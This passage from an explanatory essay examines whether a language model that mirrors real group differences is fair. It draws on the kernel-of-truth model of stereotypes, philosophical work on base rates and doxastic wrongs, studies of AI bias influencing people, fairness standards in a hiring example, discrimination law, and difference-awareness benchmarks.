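2. It is reasonable to use a real difference between groups when judging one of their members.
3. A judgement that is reasonable on the evidence treats nobody unfairly.
4. A model that repeats what is already true of society adds no unfairness of its own.

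The claim that a model's associations match real differences between groups is stronger than the claim that they match people's beliefs, but the two are easy to confuse. Most comparisons between models and people concern beliefs. If a model's associations match the 1933 Princeton survey, they reflect students' opinions, which are not evidence of how hard African Americans worked. Garg and colleagues could separate beliefs from real differences for gender and occupations, and found that word vectors matched people's beliefs more closely than they matched employment figures.

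Many racial stereotypes cannot be checked against real figures. Governments record occupations and incomes, but they do not measure laziness, and unemployment or hours worked are poor substitutes because they depend on which jobs employers offer. The defence that a model only reflects real differences is therefore weakest for character traits, which make up much of the stereotype of African Americans.

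Even where the figures exist, accuracy is the right standard for only some requests. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes descriptive questions, about how the world is, from normative ones, about how it should be. Many bias tests use prompts that are neither, such as "The woman worked as", which doesn't specify whether the answer should match employment statistics. Similarly, a novelist who asks for a character isn't necessarily asking for a typical one.

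### How a real difference becomes a false picture

A stereotype can start from a real difference and still mislead. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, give a mathematical account of how this happens, building on the idea that stereotypes contain a "kernel of truth". In their model, people think first of the traits that distinguish a group from others, and then overestimate how common those traits are. A likelihood ratio measures how distinctive a trait t is of group G, compared with another group:

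R(t) = P(t | G) / P(t | comparison group)

Many people picture Florida's residents as elderly, although only about 17% are over 65, because Florida differs most from the rest of the country in that age group. Similarly, many people associate red hair with the Irish, although only about 10% of Irish people have it, because it is even rarer elsewhere.

If 10% of one group and 5% of another have a trait, the ratio is 2, so the trait is twice as typical of the first group. Yet 90% of that group lack it. One version of the model calculates what people come to believe:

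believed share with trait t = P(t | G) × R(t)^θ / Σ [P(s | G) × R(s)^θ]

The sum covers every possibility s, here having the trait or lacking it. The number θ sets how strongly distinctiveness distorts belief, and at zero there is no distortion. For the group in which 10% have the trait, the ratio for lacking it is 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95. With θ at 1, the believed share with the trait is (0.10 × 2) / (0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 0.95), or about 19%.

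| | Real share | Believed, θ = 1 | Believed, θ = 2 | Believed, θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group where the trait is more common | 10% | 19% | 33% | 51% |
| Group where the trait is less common | 5% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

A real gap of five percentage points becomes a believed gap of about 17 points when θ is 1 and about 50 points when θ is 3, though the direction of the gap is correct in both cases.

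The distortion is most misleading when groups are alike. Bordalo and colleagues prove that if two groups have the same ranking of types of person from most to least common, at least one group's most distinctive type isn't its most common. They apply this to ethnic stereotypes about crime and terrorism, which are misleading because most people in every group are honest and peaceful. They also predict that a group's stereotype will change with the group it is compared to. In a laboratory test with groups of ordinary objects, people's estimates for one group did shift when the researchers changed the group shown beside it.

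The theory describes how people come to exaggerate a real difference between groups, but it doesn't show that any particular racial stereotype began with one. Bordalo and colleagues cite some studies that found people's beliefs about the academic ability and income of racial groups roughly accurate, and others that found exaggeration, for instance about poverty. They quote the psychologist David Schneider's summary that "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups are sometimes accurate".

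Association scores for language models, such as those of Hofmann and colleagues, often have the same form as this likelihood ratio. They measure how distinctive a trait is of a group, so a developer can't defend a high score by pointing out that the trait is slightly more common in that group.

#### Do models exaggerate real differences?

*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) applied this account to six language models, none released after 2024. It studied American political parties, not racial groups. Parties are convenient because surveys record what their supporters think. In the American National Election Studies, Democrats and Republicans gave their own positions on issues such as health insurance, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. Respondents also estimated where each party stood, and the models were given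 the same estimation task.

The researchers measured exaggeration with a number γ:

estimate for Republicans = (1 + γ) × Republicans' real average − γ × Democrats' real average

If the real averages are 4.5 for Republicans and 3.5 for Democrats, a γ of zero gives the correct answer of 4.5 for Republicans. People's average γ was 0.44, which would give 4.94. The models' averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini, and the highest of these would give 6.16. The models mostly got the direction of the difference right but exaggerated it more than people did.

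Some of the exaggeration may not be an error. The supporters described their own views, while the estimates were for "the Democratic Party" and "the Republican Party", whose official positions may be further apart than their voters'. This mismatch affects people's and models' estimates equally, so it doesn't explain why the models exaggerated more. The results also varied widely between issues, and on a questionnaire about moral values Llama 3 8B didn't exaggerate on average. If models treat racial groups the same way, they would exaggerate even real differences between them, but Jeoung and colleagues did not test this.

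### Judging a person by group rates

Even when a difference between groups is real and a model has its size right, using it to judge an individual can look like both good reasoning and an insult. *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (Gendler, 2011) describes what happened to John Hope Franklin, a Black historian, when he gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington in 1995 to celebrate receiving the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin was one of the club's very few Black members, while nearly all of its many attendants were Black.

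Ignoring such background rates is usually a mistake. Gendler takes an example from a CIA training manual. A pilot who identifies aircraft correctly 80% of the time reports a Cambodian fighter in an area where 85% of the fighters are Vietnamese and the rest Cambodian. Out of 100 fighters, the pilot will correctly identify 12 as Cambodian and mistake 17 Vietnamese fighters for Cambodian ones, so a report of a Cambodian fighter is right only 12 times in 29, or 41% of the time. The woman at the club seems to have taken background rates into account, as the manual recommends.

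Gendler concludes that people who reject racism but live in a society divided by race face a dilemma. They can ignore facts about how race correlates with social position, which is irrational, or they can learn those facts, acquire the associations that come with them, and work to keep those associations under control. She cites experiments in which white students did worse on a test of mental control after talking to a Black experimenter, especially if they had shown strong bias on the Implicit Association Test. This part of her evidence has weakened, because a 2016 replication by more than 20 laboratories found almost no sign of a related effect, that using self-control leaves people with less of it.

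Madva, in *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias*, thinks the dilemma is avoidable. On his view, the trouble comes from how readily a stereotype comes to mind, so a person can know a stereotype and still keep it from coming to mind when it shouldn't. *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue*, a blog post that introduces the chapter, adds that people who knew no stereotypes could not recognise when someone was being wronged by one. Madva's answer may suit language models better than people, because a model doesn't tire from suppressing an association, and Karvonen and Marks showed that editing a model's internal activity can weaken the effect of race on its decisions.

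The Cosmos Club story is also a weaker case for using group rates than it seems. Franklin pointed out that all the attendants wore uniforms and that he did not. If so, the chance that a man without a uniform was an attendant was zero, whatever the club's racial make-up. Group rates usually matter much less once there is good evidence about the person. Suppose again that 10% of one group and 5% of another have a trait that an employer wants to avoid, and that people without the trait are 20 times as likely to get a good reference as people with it. Among people with a good reference, about 0.6% of the first group and 0.3% of the second have the trait, so the gap shrinks from five percentage points to about 0.3.

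When evidence about individuals is poor, using group rates may make predictions more accurate overall, but it can still be unfair to individuals because the mistakes fall unevenly across groups. Gendler quotes an argument by the psychologists Hal Arkes and Philip Tetlock about criminal trials. If crime rates differ between groups, courts could reduce crime by requiring less evidence to convict members of the group with the higher rate, but they would then convict more innocent people from that group. An innocent defendant could reasonably call this unfair even if the statistics were perfect.

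#### Can a belief wrong someone?

Some philosophers think that a judgement can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu describes a waiter called Spencer who believes that a Black diner will tip less than a white one. Spencer cites research in which Black diners tipped less on average, feels no hostility and isn't careless with the evidence. Basu argues that he still wrongs the diner. Racist acts, false beliefs and ill will can't explain this wrong, because the case excludes all three. Her argument starts from the premise that Spencer seems to do something wrong, so it will not persuade someone who thinks he doesn't.

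*Radical moral encroachment* (Basu, 2019) suggests that the evidence a belief needs depends on what is morally at stake. A statistic might justify a guess about which umbrella someone will buy, but not a belief that demeans them. *Doxastic wrongs, non-spurious generalizations and particularized beliefs* argues that a belief can wrong someone without being false or negative, which would mean that flattering stereotypes can wrong people too.

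Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, reply that beliefs never wrong anyone in themselves. They imagine a recovering drinker who comes home smelling of wine that a colleague spilled. If the drinker's partner concludes that the drinking has started again, the belief hurts. But it would hurt in much the same way if the partner only went from 10% to 80% confident. A stricter standard for forming beliefs doesn't explain what is wrong with that change, since the partner has only adjusted to the evidence. Enoch and Spectre think the real wrong is a hostile attitude, an accusation or a failure to ask for an explanation first.

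Their example helps in thinking about language models, which produce probabilities. A model that gave a diner a 70% chance of tipping badly would satisfy a rule against firm beliefs, but the diner might object just as strongly. Cases like Spencer's may also involve an ordinary mistake. Basu mentions Jessie Munton's view that people misjudge where a statistic applies, as when they use a national average to make predictions about the customers of one expensive restaurant.

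The dispute matters little for hiring, because Enoch and Spectre accept that people can wrong others by acting on a belief or by not looking for more evidence. An employer who rejects applicants based on group rates may do both. The dispute matters more for a model that only associates a group with a trait and makes no decisions about anyone.

### Does biased output change people?

A model that mirrors a stereotype could also reinforce it, contrary to the remaining claim in the developer's defence, that mirroring adds nothing. Economists have long known that predictions about groups can be self-fulfilling. If employers expect less of a group, its members have less reason to train for skilled jobs. Dylan Glover, Amanda Pallais and William Pariente found something similar in French supermarkets, where cashiers from minority groups performed worse on days when they worked under managers with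 stronger implicit bias. A model that many employers use could spread one set of expectations much further than any manager could.

Biased output can also influence people's decisions. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose job candidates with recommendations from simulated AI systems. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, they favoured it too in up to 90% of cases. Having a person make the final decision is therefore a weak safeguard. People may have trusted the system's assessment of the candidates, so the result doesn't show that anyone's beliefs about race changed.

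Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, came closer to testing beliefs. They showed people AI-generated pictures of financial managers, most of whom were white men. Before seeing the pictures, participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager about 32% of the time. Afterwards, they did so about 38% of the time. The choices of people who saw abstract patterns instead did not change significantly. The shift was modest and was measured soon after people saw the pictures. Neither experiment tested whether months of reading a chatbot's stories would strengthen someone's belief that Black people are lazy. The evidence that biased output affects decisions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changes lasting beliefs.

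### Fairness standards in a hiring case

People who reject the defence from accuracy can still disagree about what a fair model would do. Suppose a shop uses a model to recommend applicants, and 100 white and 100 Black people apply. Sixty of the white applicants and 40 of the Black applicants have a year's shop experience, perhaps because other shops in the town used to turn Black applicants away.

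| The model recommends | White applicants | Black applicants | Same result if the name changes? | Equal rates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a year's experience | 60 | 40 | Yes | No |
| The 50 most experienced in each group | 50 | 50 | No | Yes |
| Everyone who passes a test of skill, which half of each group pass | 50 | 50 | Yes | Yes |

Equal treatment requires that a model's recommendation stay the same when only the racial cue changes. Paired audits test this, and many recent models fail by favouring Black names. The experience rule meets the standard because it recommends an applicant with a year's experience under any name. However, equal treatment does not correct for earlier unfairness that affected what is in the résumés.

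The equal-rates standard requires the model to recommend the same share of each group. Applying it would expose the effect of the other shops' discrimination, but a model can meet it by using a different cut-off for each race, so the outcome depends on the applicant's name. The two standards conflict only if the shop insists on experience. If a skills test predicts good work as well as experience does, the shop can satisfy both by using the test instead.

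Under a third standard, difference awareness, a fair model treats groups differently when there is a good reason to and alike when there isn't. Wang and colleagues give the example of a shop that bans headwear, and ask which item it might forbid an interviewee to wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. American law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice, so the answer is the cap. A model that treated both simply as headwear would get this wrong. In the case of the 200 applicants, a difference-aware model might take into account why fewer Black applicants have experience and recommend reconsidering the requirement. People would disagree about whether it should go further and prefer Black applicants, so applying difference awareness requires first deciding which reasons are good.

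#### Discrimination law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of race, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral rule that disadvantages a racial group without sufficient justification. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both in employment. Its exception for genuine job requirements applies to religion, sex and national origin but not to race, and a 1991 amendment bars employers from using different cut-offs for different races on employment tests. Choosing the 50 most experienced applicants of each race would therefore be legally very risky. White applicants could also sue, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that members of a majority group need no extra evidence to do so.

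The experience rule could amount to disparate impact. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign, and 40% is two-thirds of 60%. The shop would have to show that the job requires experience, and could still lose if it had refused to adopt an equally good test with less effect on Black applicants. In April 2025, a presidential order told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. But the order couldn't repeal the statute, and applicants can still sue under it themselves. In 2024, a federal judge in California let a Black applicant proceed with a disparate impact claim against Workday, which makes hiring software.

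European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination is lawful only in narrow circumstances, such as a genuine job requirement. A neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The directive also allows member states to take positive action to make up for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin. Under both systems, the statistical accuracy of a model's assumption about a racial group is not a defence to direct discrimination.

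### When a model should recognise group differences

Most bias tests give models higher scores for treating groups alike. Of the 37 tests that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 32 were built on the assumption that this is always right. They therefore wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, models should distinguish between groups on half of the questions and treat them the same on the other half.

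Each model gets two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model drew a distinction where none was called for. A model that picks the right group on 600 of the 1,000 questions calling for a distinction, and wrongly draws one on 200 of the questions that don't, scores 0.6 on difference awareness and 600 / 800, or 0.75, on contextual awareness. Guessing would give a third on each.

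The study tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two well-known tests of equal treatment but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models were better at contextual awareness but no better at difference awareness. Instructing the models to be unbiased nearly always lowered their difference awareness. With that instruction, some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer to neither sex. Encouraging the models to notice differences led them to draw distinctions where they shouldn't. The scores combine race with religion, sex and other categories, so they don't show how well the models handled race.

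*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that models can often identify the relevant difference but default to equal treatment because that rule is easier to apply. Results improved on four benchmarks when ten models were told to identify the differences that mattered before deciding. This fits the paper's explanation, but telling a model to look for differences may also make it more likely to find them.

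#### History and the detection of abuse

A model that ignores race can get history wrong. In 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. It also suggested Benedict Cumberbatch, a white British actor, to play the last emperor of China. Answering questions about segregation or slavery also requires describing false and insulting beliefs.

Recognising abuse requires knowledge of stereotypes too. In one question, Wang and colleagues ask which is more harmful, a joke that Africans take out loans to buy food or the same joke about Europeans. The joke about Africans draws on a stereotype of poverty, and a model that hadn't learned the stereotype would have no reason to rate it as more harmful. The difference matters to moderators, who often have to decide how urgently to deal with a post as well as whether to remove it. A model could also use this knowledge to write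 the joke, but a developer who erased the knowledge to prevent that would make such jokes harder for the model to detect.

Corvi and colleagues define stereotyping by what an utterance does, which helps to separate these uses. Explaining that students in 1933 called African Americans lazy reports a stereotype, while writing that African Americans are lazy applies one. Their account is more contentious where it classes some demands for equal treatment as harmful. They count statements that a group should get no special treatment as erasure, the failure to recognise a group or its circumstances. Someone who thinks the law should ignore race would see that as a statement of principle, and would have reason to reject a bias score that counted it as harm. Wang and colleagues face the same difficulty with their questions about values, such as whether to make a greater effort to recruit Black management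 analysts. They let users choose which sets of questions to apply and advise against averaging the results into one score.
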